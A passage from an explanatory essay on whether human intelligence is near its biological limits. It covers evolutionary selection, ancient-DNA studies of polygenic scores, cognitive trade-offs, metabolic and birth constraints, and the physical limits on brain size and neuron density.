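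Another difficulty is that a universal computer still needs the right program. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that generality comes in degrees, using the example of predicting coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession can learn any coin's bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2) on the next toss. But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a chance of one third, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every toss. An ideal method called Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program could generate, including many that people would miss. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it doesn't prove that a more general mind could exist. Deutsch could also answer that predicting is not explaining, and that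 people invented the method. But the example makes it less obvious that the human mind is as general as a mind can be.

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that there are truths humans can never understand. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. Monkeys cannot understand electrons, and McGinn thinks humans likewise cannot understand the link between brain and consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their abilities. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that the inborn structure that makes a mind good at some things must make it bad at others.

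If these limits come from the design that all human brains share, von Neumann had them too, and so would someone far more able. McGinn and Chomsky should therefore expect outliers to be better at the problems people can already solve and no better at the mysteries. A new kind of ability would require a new kind of brain. (Chomsky thinks that this may have happened once, when a single mutation gave one of our ancestors the core of language.)

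The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys can't even ask questions about electrons. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and nobody has shown that we can understand a question but never be able to understand its answer. McGinn can say that asking is sometimes easier than answering. But it is hard to tell a problem that people can never solve from one that nobody has solved yet. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we would never know what stars are made of, but about 25 years later physicists were finding out by analysing starlight.

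Nobody has been born with a new kind of mental ability, but this can't settle the dispute because both sides expect it. Deutsch thinks no other kinds exist, while McGinn and Chomsky think other minds could have them but humans keep being born with the same kind of brain.

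## Has natural selection had the time and the reason to maximise intelligence?

Natural selection has had plenty of time to raise human intelligence, but it has probably never steadily favoured maximising it. Cannell's selection premise requires both the time and the steady pressure. According to that premise, if intelligence helps people survive, evolution should already have maximised it, so the lack of better brains suggests that few are possible. But selection increases a trait only while the increase leads to more surviving offspring, once its drawbacks are included.

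### What selection maximises

Suppose that an extra SD of intelligence gives a group of early humans 3% more surviving children, a second SD gives 2% more and a third gives 1% more, but that each SD also requires a brain that uses more food, which reduces the number of surviving children by 1.5%. The first SD then produces a net gain of 1.5%, the second a net gain of 0.5% and the third a net loss of 0.5%. Selection will raise the average by about two SDs and stop. A third SD is possible and would still be useful, but the extra food it requires would outweigh the benefit.

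The population is then at the selection ceiling, an *equilibrium* in which people a little above or below the average leave slightly fewer descendants than people at the average. Birth weight is an example. Before modern medicine, very small and very large babies died more often than babies of medium weight, so the average stayed the same, although larger babies were clearly possible.

Selection also doesn't favour abilities that make no difference to reproduction. Being able to prove theorems didn't help anyone in the Stone Age raise more children, and Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that von Neumann had only one child.

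### How fast selection can work

Plant and animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with the *breeder's equation*:

response = heritability × selection differential

The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. The selection differential is how far the parents' average is above the average of their whole generation, counting each parent once for every surviving child. If a farmer breeds only from chickens that are on average 1 SD heavier than the flock, and weight has a heritability of 0.5, the next generation will be about 0.5 SD heavier.

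For average intelligence to rise by 1 SD in 400 generations, or about 12,000 years, it has to rise by 0.0025 SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, the parents need to be only 0.005 SD above average, which is less than a tenth of an IQ point. This would happen if people 1 SD above average raised 201 children for every 200 raised by the same number of average people, a difference that nobody living at the time could have noticed.

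So Cannell can accept that selection for intelligence is weak and still expect large effects, as long as its direction stays the same. But the equation assumes that genetic variation lasts and that the parents' advantage has genetic causes. Biologists have often measured selection for larger bodies in wild animals and then seen no change over the generations, sometimes because well-fed animals grow larger and have more young. Well-fed people may likewise have been more intelligent and had more children, without passing on any genetic advantage.

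### Why the average stays below the optimum

Even steady selection cannot keep a population at its optimum, because every generation brings new harmful mutations. Suppose that 10,000 genes matter for intelligence and that each of a child's 20,000 copies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having picked up a new fault. The average child then has 0.2 new faults. If each fault reduces its carrier's number of children by 1%, selection removes about 1% of the existing faults per generation. The number of faults settles where removals equal arrivals:

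faults per person = new faults per child ÷ cost of each fault = 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20

If each fault reduced the number of children by only 0.1%, selection would remove faults more slowly, so the average person would carry 200. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane noticed in the 1930s that the total harm is nearly the same either way. In both cases the average person has about 18% fewer children than a person with no faults.

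In the earlier model of the best possible genome, the average person is 4.5 genetic SDs below that genome if they carry 20 faults, and 14 below if they carry 200. Selection could continue for a million generations without closing either gap. Only the smaller gap fits Cannell's view, because a few people would then be born at the ceiling.

Selection has almost no effect on variants that lower ability very slightly. If each SD of ability brings 0.5% more children, a variant that lowers ability by 0.01 SD means one fewer child in 20,000 for its carriers. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, chance affects the variant's frequency at least as much as a disadvantage that small, so the variant can become common. Many of the common variants that now lower test scores slightly may have spread this way.

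### Ancient DNA from the last 18,000 years

DNA from old skeletons lets geneticists check whether selection has recently made the variants associated with intelligence more or less common. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, April 2026) is the largest such study, covering 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and 6,438 modern people. It included new DNA data from 10,016 of the ancient people, which doubled the size of the literature on ancient human DNA, according to the geneticist David Reich in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*.

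The main difficulty is migration. When farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe, their variants became common there whether or not they were useful. Variants also become more or less common by chance. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other person, and predicted from this alone how common each variant should have been in that person's population. Then they asked whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. In simplified form, their model for a variant with frequency *p* is

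ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = constant + *s* × time + effect of relatedness

where *s*, the selection coefficient, measures how strongly selection favoured the variant. If *s* differs clearly from zero, the variant became more or less common in a consistent way that relatedness does not explain.

Akbari and colleagues fitted this model to 9.7 million variants. The usual statistical test gave inflated results, so they used data on living people to set a stricter threshold. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some trait in UK Biobank, until the rate levelled off at about five times normal. They took this to be the point beyond which nearly all the signals are real. Setting the threshold there left 479 places in the genome, each with a probability above 99% of having been under selection. Their simulations of population mixing and of other kinds of selection did not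 produce the same pattern.

Some of these variants show that selection has little to do with making people better in general. One makes people with two copies 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, yet its frequency rose from about 0% to 20% in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected against some infection. Another, which makes tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies, rose to about 9%, then fell to about 3% over the last 3,000 years. The fall may have begun when tuberculosis became widespread in Europe.

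Akbari and colleagues also calculated *polygenic scores*, which weight each genetic variant by its apparent effect in people today. The average score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 ± 0.12 SD per 10,000 years, compared with 0.63 SD for years of schooling and 1.12 SD for household income. The researchers summarise such shifts as changes of about one SD. Nearly all of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago.

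If a generation is 29 years, a rise of 0.74 SD in a polygenic score over 10,000 years is about 0.002 SD per generation. A polygenic score is entirely inherited, so the breeder's equation gives a selection differential of the same size. People whose score was 1 SD above average would have had about 0.2% more surviving children than average.

If the score accounts for 10% of the variance in test results today, a 0.74 SD rise in the score corresponds to an expected gain of only about 0.23 SD in test results, or 3.5 IQ points. The real change in thinking ability could have been larger, because the score misses many relevant variants, or there may have been no change.

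Akbari and colleagues warn that test results, schooling and household income mean something only in modern societies, whereas most of this selection happened in preliterate ones. Variants that raise the three scores also tend to lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection on metabolism may have made them more common. When the researchers split the schooling score into a part related to cognition and a part related to other traits, both rose, neither clearly more than the other. They found no trend in the score for brain volume.

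### How far to trust the scores

Critics of polygenic scores worry more about false signals. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* argues that scores built from many weak associations are especially open to hidden biases, such as ancestry differences that happen to match differences in schooling. The rise in the intelligence, schooling and income scores depends on many such weak associations, since Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome to make the signals disappear.

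The researchers checked for such biases. An apparent trend in the score for height vanished once they corrected for relatedness, which suggests the correction works. They also recalculated the schooling trend using variant effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry differences are unrelated to those of ancient Europeans, and still found a clear rise. Effects measured within families, which ancestry differences can't bias, also gave a rise, but the evidence was much weaker. A rise like that would occur by chance about 2 to 3% of the time. Because the test that best excludes bias is also the least conclusive, the rise is probable but far from certain.

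Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) were more cautious in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*. They examined 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found only 31 clear signals of selection at single places in the genome, 24 of them in Europe. Their method had only about an even chance of detecting a variant with a 2% advantage in Europe, so they probably missed many weaker ones. They agree that such variants probably exist, but say that how accurately they can be identified is unresolved. To avoid false trends in polygenic scores, they used variant effects estimated in Europeans and looked for selection only outside Europe.

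An earlier study, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues, 2022), found slightly different timing. Among 827 ancient and 250 modern Europeans, genetic scores for intelligence were flat or slightly falling before farming and rose afterwards. Most of the rise came in two steps, one when farming arrived and one between the later ancient samples and people today. The arrival of Anatolian farmers could explain much of the first step. Kuijpers and colleagues note that the poorer quality of ancient DNA could explain part of the second, and Akbari and colleagues found almost no trend in the last 2,000 years.

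### Can a population be moving and still be near a ceiling?

If the scores do reflect ability, the average person of 10,000 years ago was not at any fixed biological limit. But a rise in the average is weak evidence about Cannell's ceiling, which concerns the best brains. Selection can raise the average by removing faults without changing the best possible brain.

It is also weak evidence about the gene-pool ceiling. In the model with 10,000 equally important places, one genetic SD is 71 helpful copies out of 20,000, so the average rises by one SD if the share of helpful copies goes from 50% to about 50.4%. A population's average could rise by many SDs and still be far below its gene-pool ceiling.

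The recent movement fits best with a selection ceiling that shifted. Farming changed what people ate, how they lived and which diseases they caught, so it may also have changed the level of intelligence, or of some related trait, that led to the most children. Akbari and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a population moves towards a new optimum over about 100 generations and then largely stops. The recent rise roughly fits that pattern because it faded 2,000 years ago, although it lasted longer than 100 generations.

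One group of variants may have been at equilibrium all along. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in our ancestors after they split from chimpanzees. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome, but variants in them predicted children's language ability and not their nonverbal IQ. Among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, the cognitive score from the rest of the genome rose over time, while the score from these stretches stayed flat. Casten and colleagues think that the variants' benefits for language were offset by more difficult births. (Their main language result comes from only 350 children, though larger samples gave some support.)

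Elsewhere, selection seems to have changed direction. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence that in Iceland over the last century, people with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, which lowered the average score. If the same was true of intelligence, the selection ceiling there was below the existing average, yet people more intelligent than that were still born. The change would also be slow. If parents were on average 0.02 SD below the population mean and heritability was 0.5, average IQ would fall by 0.15 points per generation, much less than the rise in test scores that Flynn noticed.

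In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks sees the 2026 study as confirming a model of accelerating evolution that he and colleagues proposed almost twenty years earlier. If he is right, the premise that selection has maximised intelligence is weaker than it looks, because a population under rapidly changing pressures has had little time to adapt fully to any of them.

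### Two million years of growing brains

The evidence for longer periods comes mostly from skulls. More than two million years ago, human brains began to grow markedly larger. *Human brain evolution in a Malthusian economy* (Chu, 2024) uses an economic model to explain why. In the model, average brain size rises as long as the mental advantage of a larger brain outweighs the burden of its extra energy needs.

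Human brains grew extremely slowly by the standards of the breeder's equation, roughly doubling in size over the last two million years. The standard deviation (SD) of brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about seven SDs if each SD counts as a 10% increase. Spread over 69,000 generations, that is 0.0001 SD per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, parents needed brains only 0.0002 SD larger than average. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) cites a published estimate of 0.0004 per generation for brain weight during the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages.

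At the pace of 1 SD in 400 generations, the same growth would have taken about 80,000 years. It actually took 25 times as long, so lack of time can hardly have been the obstacle. Perhaps larger brains brought no net advantage for most of the period, selection kept changing direction, or each increase had to wait for a rare mutation that made it worthwhile. In the first two cases, brains would have been close to a selection ceiling that rose slowly.

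Yudkowsky draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same history. He notes that the body can use energy anywhere, so at equilibrium a little more energy should add about the same number of offspring whether it goes to the brain or to the immune system. Otherwise, selection would shift energy from one to the other. A mutation might then let the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough would respond to more efficient bulbs by spending less on lighting.

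But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as people sometimes spend more on lighting when it gets cheaper because they use so much more of it (the Jevons paradox). He concludes that as brains grew, there was no sharp fall in how much extra tissue improved thinking, or in how much improved thinking helped our ancestors reproduce. That counts against Cannell's view that improvements to a brain soon bring smaller and smaller gains.

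The inference is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Cooking and hunting could have made energy easier to obtain, in which case brains would have grown without any improvement in their design. Much of the benefit may also have come from outwitting other people. In that kind of competition, a small lead can result in many more children, even if each further gain in ability is smaller than the one before. Yudkowsky also accepts that we can't use this history to calculate how much more capable a larger brain of the same design would be.

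Human brains reached about their present size by around 300,000 years ago and have not grown much since. Neanderthals may have had larger ones. Some anthropologists think human brains have shrunk since the last ice age, by as much as a tenth on some estimates, while others find no reliable decline. The genetic score for brain volume has stayed flat, which does not support a recent genetic decline, although changes in nutrition could also affect brain size. Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that the benefits of extra brain tissue have levelled off, so brains now shrink as they become more efficient.

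A smaller brain is not necessarily less able. Brain size and IQ correlate at about 0.3. If the correlation arose entirely because larger brains work better, a 10% (1 SD) reduction in brain size would lower IQ by about 4.5 points, and modest improvements in the brain's design could make up for it.

### The stupidest species that could do it

Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and rejects the idea that we are the most intelligent species biology could produce. He says we filled that role because we got there first. Brains change over hundreds of thousands of years, but once people can accumulate knowledge, they can go from farming to computers in about 12,000. A species that slowly becomes more intelligent should therefore build a civilisation soon after it becomes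 capable of one, before its brain has improved much further.

The fossil record fits this only roughly. If human brains were already their modern size 300,000 years ago, people went nearly all of that time without farming. Several populations then began to farm independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that they had needed a better climate rather than better brains.

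Still, brains grew so slowly that the delay made little difference. At 0.0001 SD per generation, 300,000 years would add only about 1 SD. So even if humans could have started a civilisation that early, they would still have been close to the minimum intelligence needed when they did start one. At the pace of the recent rise in polygenic scores, however, 300,000 years would add 22 SDs, and Bostrom's claim would fail. Such a rapid rise can't have continued for so long, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate.

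Bostrom's claim concerns the minimum intelligence needed for a civilisation. A species could be close to both that minimum and the neural ceiling if the two were close together. But that would be a coincidence, because the minimum depends on what it takes to accumulate knowledge and the ceiling depends on what neurons can do.

### Why hasn't it evolved already?

The selection premise can also be put as a challenge to anyone who thinks better brains are possible. If a change would improve us, why have we not already evolved to be that way? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the *evolutionary optimality challenge*, which they devised for judging drugs and other ways of enhancing people. They think the question deserves respect because evolution has built things far more complex than any engineer has, but they describe three kinds of good answer.

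Circumstances may have changed since human intelligence evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, a burden that matters much less to people with plenty to eat. Reading and arithmetic are also too recent for selection to have favoured them much. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve such skills, though perhaps by making smell or navigation worse.

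Another possible answer is that selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, while people also want things that don't. Many people are glad to have contraception, for example, though selection would never favour it. Exceptional mathematical ability may be similar if it never helped anyone raise more children.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the trait, as with steel bones, or has not yet done so. Bostrom and colleagues note that people might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one becomes infected more often, so selection may keep it from disappearing. Even when nothing blocks a helpful mutation, it spreads slowly. With an advantage of 0.1%, it takes about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to half. That is about 270,000 years, almost as long as our species has existed.

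A brain far better than von Neumann's might not have evolved because it would have needed too much food, brought its owner no extra children, or required a redesign that evolution could not reach in small steps. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that neurons could not form one.

The challenge is much harder to meet for a simple change that would have helped hunter-gatherers with few drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg are wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. The same question applies to the mice with extra NR2B. A better memory would surely help a wild mouse, so why don't all mice have the change? The modified mice react more strongly to inflammation, which may be part of the answer.

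## What costs and physical limits hold brains back?

Our ancestors needed more food to support larger brains, which also made births more dangerous, and a brain that is better at one task may be worse at another. These drawbacks help explain why evolution stopped where it did, but plentiful food and modern surgery have made two of them much less serious. Physics sets firmer limits, because signals take longer to cross a larger brain and very thin nerve fibres fire at random. But physics seems to make each further improvement less worthwhile without stopping improvement at any particular point. Whales have more neurons in the cortex than we do, and parrots pack theirs more tightly.

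### When to stop

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why we aren't smarter already. They were considering drugs that improve thinking, as Bostrom and Sandberg were with their optimality challenge. They argued that selection balances each mental trait against other needs, so having more of a trait isn't always better.

Even within a single task, a person can have too much of a useful trait such as persistence. Suppose a gatherer picks berries from bushes that are five minutes' walk apart. She picks quickly at first and then more slowly as the bush empties, so that after *t* minutes she has a share *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) of its berries. (Hills and Hertwig use this curve, in seconds, for attention to a mental goal.) Counting the walk, she collects *F*(*t*) ÷ (*t* + 5) bushfuls per minute. She does best if she leaves when her current rate of picking, *F*′(*t*),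 has dropped to that average:

*F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*) ÷ (*t* + 5)

This happens after about 2.9 minutes, when she has picked 83% of the bush's berries. If she always left after one minute, she would collect 28% fewer berries per minute, and if she always stayed for ten, 36% fewer. A graph of her berries per minute against her persistence is an upside-down U.

Much thinking involves deciding when to stop. A mathematician has to judge when to abandon a failing approach, and a doctor when to stop ordering tests. A drug that lengthens concentration should therefore help people who give up too soon and harm people who already stop at about the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite experiments that roughly fit this prediction. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. Amphetamines helped weak performers on a word-association task and made strong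 performers worse.

But a limit on persistence doesn't limit ability. A gatherer who picks twice as fast should leave after 1.9 minutes, and she will collect 25% more berries per minute. Her graph is still an upside-down U, but its peak is higher. The drug experiments suggest a best amount of focus, but they don't show how well a mind could perform with that amount.

### When one ability costs another

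Improving one ability may also weaken another. Suppose a brain divides 100 units of tissue between two abilities, and its score on each ability is the square root of the tissue given to that ability. An equal split gives a score of 7.1 on both. Moving 20 units from one to the other raises one score to 8.4 and lowers the other to 5.5, so the loss of 1.6 is larger than the gain of 1.3. Hills and Hertwig argue that any trait at an evolutionary equilibrium must have this asymmetry, because otherwise selection would have moved it further.

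Hills and Hertwig's clearest evidence comes from savants, people who have one spectacular skill and do poorly at most other things. They also cite experiments that produced savant-like skills in healthy people by temporarily suppressing part of the brain with magnetic pulses. Another case is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed limitless to the psychologist Alexander Luria. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression, so each face kept looking different. Hills and Hertwig suggest that people need to lose details to form general ideas.

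Milder examples occur in ordinary people. Those with a large working memory do better on many tests but often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring, though that may just mean they are good at ignoring things. Hills and Hertwig accept that an enhanced "supermind", better at everything, is possible, but consider it "extremely unlikely".

They also rely on a much weaker case. Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending proposed in 2006 that some inherited diseases, such as Tay–Sachs, are common among Ashkenazi Jews because carriers of the variants are more intelligent. Geneticists including Neil Risch and Montgomery Slatkin had already argued that chance could explain why the diseases are common, since the population descends from few founders. Cochran and his colleagues also did not compare carriers' test scores with those of their non-carrier siblings, so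 their proposal is not good evidence of a trade-off.

### How strong are these trade-offs?

Savants attract attention because the contrast between their abilities is so great. Many are autistic or have a brain injury, so the same condition may cause both the skill and the difficulties, without any trade-off between them. Shereshevsky is a single case, and von Neumann, who was also famous for his memory, could still think abstractly.

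The test scores of ordinary people are better evidence. If being good at one thing usually meant being bad at another, scores on different tests would be negatively correlated. Carroll found positive correlations in all of his 400 studies.

This doesn't rule out trade-offs. Rich households tend to have both larger homes and more expensive cars, although no household can spend the same pound twice. The correlation is positive because incomes differ more than spending habits do. Similarly, some people may have more or better brain tissue to divide among their abilities. With 150 units instead of 100, the brain in the example would score 8.7 on both tasks. A trade-off affects how a brain should divide its resources but doesn't limit their total.

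Hills and Hertwig say that selection found the best available compromise under the conditions our ancestors faced. They deny that the mind is optimal or that nobody can improve it. Their argument is for a selection ceiling, which can rise when conditions change.

### Food and birth

The need for food probably held brains back the most. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that a newborn's brain uses 65% of the energy its body burns at rest. It also describes the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work on how apes fuel their brains. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9% of their calories, and they spend up to eight hours a day finding food. Humans have 86 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could fuel so many only because they learned to cook, which lets the body extract more energy from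 the same food. She thinks this began about 1.5 million years ago, though archaeologists disagree about when cooking became common.

A brain twice the size of ours would need another 300 to 400 kilocalories a day, about as many as a cheese sandwich contains. A forager might not find that much extra food in a bad year.

The other obvious limit is birth. A baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and the usual explanation is that a much wider pelvis would make walking less efficient. Caesarean sections have made the tight fit far less dangerous where hospitals are good. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so faster or longer growth during childhood could produce a larger adult brain without a larger head at birth.

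So if food and childbirth limited the size of our ancestors' brains, people today could support larger ones. But evolution has had only a few generations to respond to the change, far too few for anyone to have been born with a brain that takes full advantage of it.

### Are very intelligent people more often ill?

High intelligence might harm health. For example, a brain that reacts more strongly to everything could be more prone to anxiety or depression. If so, natural selection could favor less than the highest possible intelligence.

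The best recent evidence links higher intelligence to a lower risk of mental disorder, not a higher one. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) compared the army test scores of 272,351 Norwegian men, taken at about 18, with the diagnoses their doctors recorded between the ages of 36 and 40. Almost every man born in Norway in the same years took the tests, so few could choose whether to be in the study. Doctors had recorded a mental disorder for 30% of the lowest-scoring group and 10% of the highest-scoring group, roughly the top 4%, and the risk fell steadily as scores rose. The pattern was weaker but still present between brothers, so family background can't be the whole explanation. Nordmo and colleagues could not rule out that part of the difference arises because very able men are less likely to see a doctor.

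Bipolar disorder was the exception, as it had hardly any link to ability. It is also the disorder for which earlier research most clearly suggested that high ability has a disadvantage. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 review, describes two long-term studies in which people of high ability were more likely to develop bipolar disorder, though less likely to develop other mental disorders. One of the two studies counted everyone with an IQ above 115 as highly able, so it is weak evidence about outliers.

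Surveys of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on an intelligence test, suggest much worse health. *Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* (Fries, Baudson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed about 600 members in five European countries. Seventeen per cent said they had been diagnosed with depression, more than four times the rate in the general population, and diagnosed anxiety was nearly four times as common. Allergies, asthma and autoimmune diseases were not clearly more common, although an earlier survey of 3,715 American members had found that they were.

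Fries and colleagues warn that Mensa members may differ from other intelligent people. Their comparison figures also look unreliable. The members reported only a quarter as much back pain as the general population, and it is hard to believe that intelligence protects the spine so well. (More likely, the surveys asked about back pain in different ways.)

Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity*, explain why studying members of a high-IQ society could give misleading results about mental health. Children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem, so people who know they have a high IQ are more likely than others to have had problems. To avoid this bias, the researchers used UK Biobank, whose participants had all taken some of the same tests. They compared 16,137 people who scored more than 2 SDs above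 the British average with 236,273 people who scored within 2 SDs of it. The higher-scoring group had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder, and no mental disorder was clearly more common among them. Bipolar disorder was too rare in the sample for a reliable comparison.

The able group had 13% higher odds of having an allergy and 93% higher odds of being short-sighted. Education explained only a little of the difference in eyesight. Short sight could have been a handicap to a hunter, though it develops much less often in children who spend their days outdoors.

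These studies make it unlikely that IQs of around 130 come with generally worse health. They provide almost no evidence about people at von Neumann's level. Among 16,137 people above 2 SDs, we would expect only about 0.2 to be above 5 SDs, so health problems that began there would not show up.

### Why larger brains lose speed

Physical limits would remain even if food were unlimited and births were safe. A 2011 Scientific American article surveyed these limits, beginning with size. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as to cross a honeybee's.

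The obvious remedy is to use thicker axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons. But doubling an axon's width also doubles its energy use, and makes signals only about 40% faster. Suppose a brain became twice as wide in every direction and its signals still had to cross it in the same time. They would need to travel twice as fast, so each axon would have to be four times as wide. It would also be twice as long, and would take up 32 times as much space in a brain only 8 times as large. (Axons with thick insulation do better, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width.)

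Larger species have thicker axons, but not thick enough to prevent delays, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Their brains divide into more specialised areas, with dense wiring inside each one and few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards these divisions as a way of coping with size, not a sign of greater intelligence. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the brain, leaving less room for the parts of neurons that do the computing.

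The long connections may matter a lot. In 2009, Edward Bullmore and colleagues studied 29 people and found better working memory in those whose brain areas communicated most directly. Emiliano Santarnecchi reported a similar link with IQ in 2014. But in 2018, Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues found no link between intelligence and how directly brain areas communicated in about 1,100 people, so the earlier results may have been partly due to chance.

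Brains would also slow only gradually as they grew. A brain with twice the volume of ours would be only 26% wider, so its signals would take about 26% longer to cross it if its axons were no thicker. Someone with such a brain might react a little more slowly but still solve harder problems.

### Why neurons can't shrink much

If larger brains are slow, another way to add neurons is to fit more of them into the same space, but smaller neurons are noisier. A neuron produces its electrical pulses with *ion channels*, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. These valves are so small that heat alone can open or shut them. A neuron has many channels, so a few errors make no difference, much as a poll of 1,000 people is more reliable than a poll of ten.

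A thinner axon has room for fewer channels. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated in the 2000s that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres across, several hundred times thinner than a hair. At that width, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that many axons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are close to the physical limit.

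Noise is partly an energy problem. Stiffer ion channels would open at random less often, but the cell would need more energy to open them to send a signal. Neurons already use about four-fifths of the cortex's energy to communicate.

Laughlin's limit applies to the thinnest possible axon. He doubts that there is a hard limit on what a whole brain can do, and instead expects diminishing returns from putting more resources into it.

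The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gives another reason to think that the basic design of brains has little room for improvement. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and remembering events have the same basic arrangement. A solution that evolves repeatedly may well be the best available. But all these brains evolved in small steps from similar cells, so a better design that such steps can't reach would not have appeared. The shared circuits also handle tasks that animals have faced for hundreds of millions of years, unlike mathematics.

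### How large could a brain usefully be?

The Dutch neuroscientist Michel Hofman extended the trends found in existing brains to larger ones, in which wiring takes up a growing share of the space. In his model, the brain's capacity to process information peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and falls in larger brains.

Hofman's limit is roughly 2.6 times the size of the average human brain, which is about 1,350 cubic centimetres. Ten successive increases of 10% would reach it. If each increase added 4.5 IQ points, the most that the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests, the average would rise by about 45 points. The true figure should be lower, because in Hofman's model the gains shrink to zero at the peak. His limit also assumes that larger brains would keep the present design. But even a model that predicts a maximum brain size puts humans well short of it.

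### What other brains show

Brains of the same mass can contain very different numbers of neurons, depending on the species. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so doubling brain mass adds only about 60% more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small as brain size increases across species, so doubling the mass roughly doubles the number of neurons. According to Scientific American, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human.

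Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* gives counts for several large brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published counts for birds, whose forebrain has an area called the pallium that does much of the work of a mammal's cortex. Researchers used different counting methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
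|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | about 20 billion |
| Elephant | nearly 5 kg | about 250 billion | about 6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3 kg | unknown | about 37 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

Elephants have far more neurons than we do, but about 97% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Roth thinks intelligence across species depends mainly on the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of communication between them. That would explain why elephants don't surpass us, since their cortical neurons are fewer, larger and further apart than ours.

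Pilot whales are harder to explain, because they have almost twice as many cortical neurons as humans. Their neurons are more widely spaced than ours, which slows communication. Perhaps they also use their brains for tasks we would do badly, such as finding prey in the dark by sound. Pilot whales show that a living brain can support many more cortical neurons than ours has, but the number alone doesn't guarantee anything like human intelligence.

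Some birds have more tightly packed neurons than primates do. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, although its brain weighs a quarter as much. At a macaw's average density, a human-sized brain would hold about 210 billion neurons, well over twice as many as a human brain has. Nobody knows whether such a brain would work, because neurons in a larger brain need longer connections, which would take up some of the space. But if small brains can be this dense, human neurons are probably not packed as tightly as they could be.

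### Is the brain as good as physics allows?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell makes the broader claim that the brain is about as efficient as any ordinary learning machine can be with the same power, size and experience. He puts these at 10 watts, a radius of 10 centimetres and about 10 billion moments of experience.

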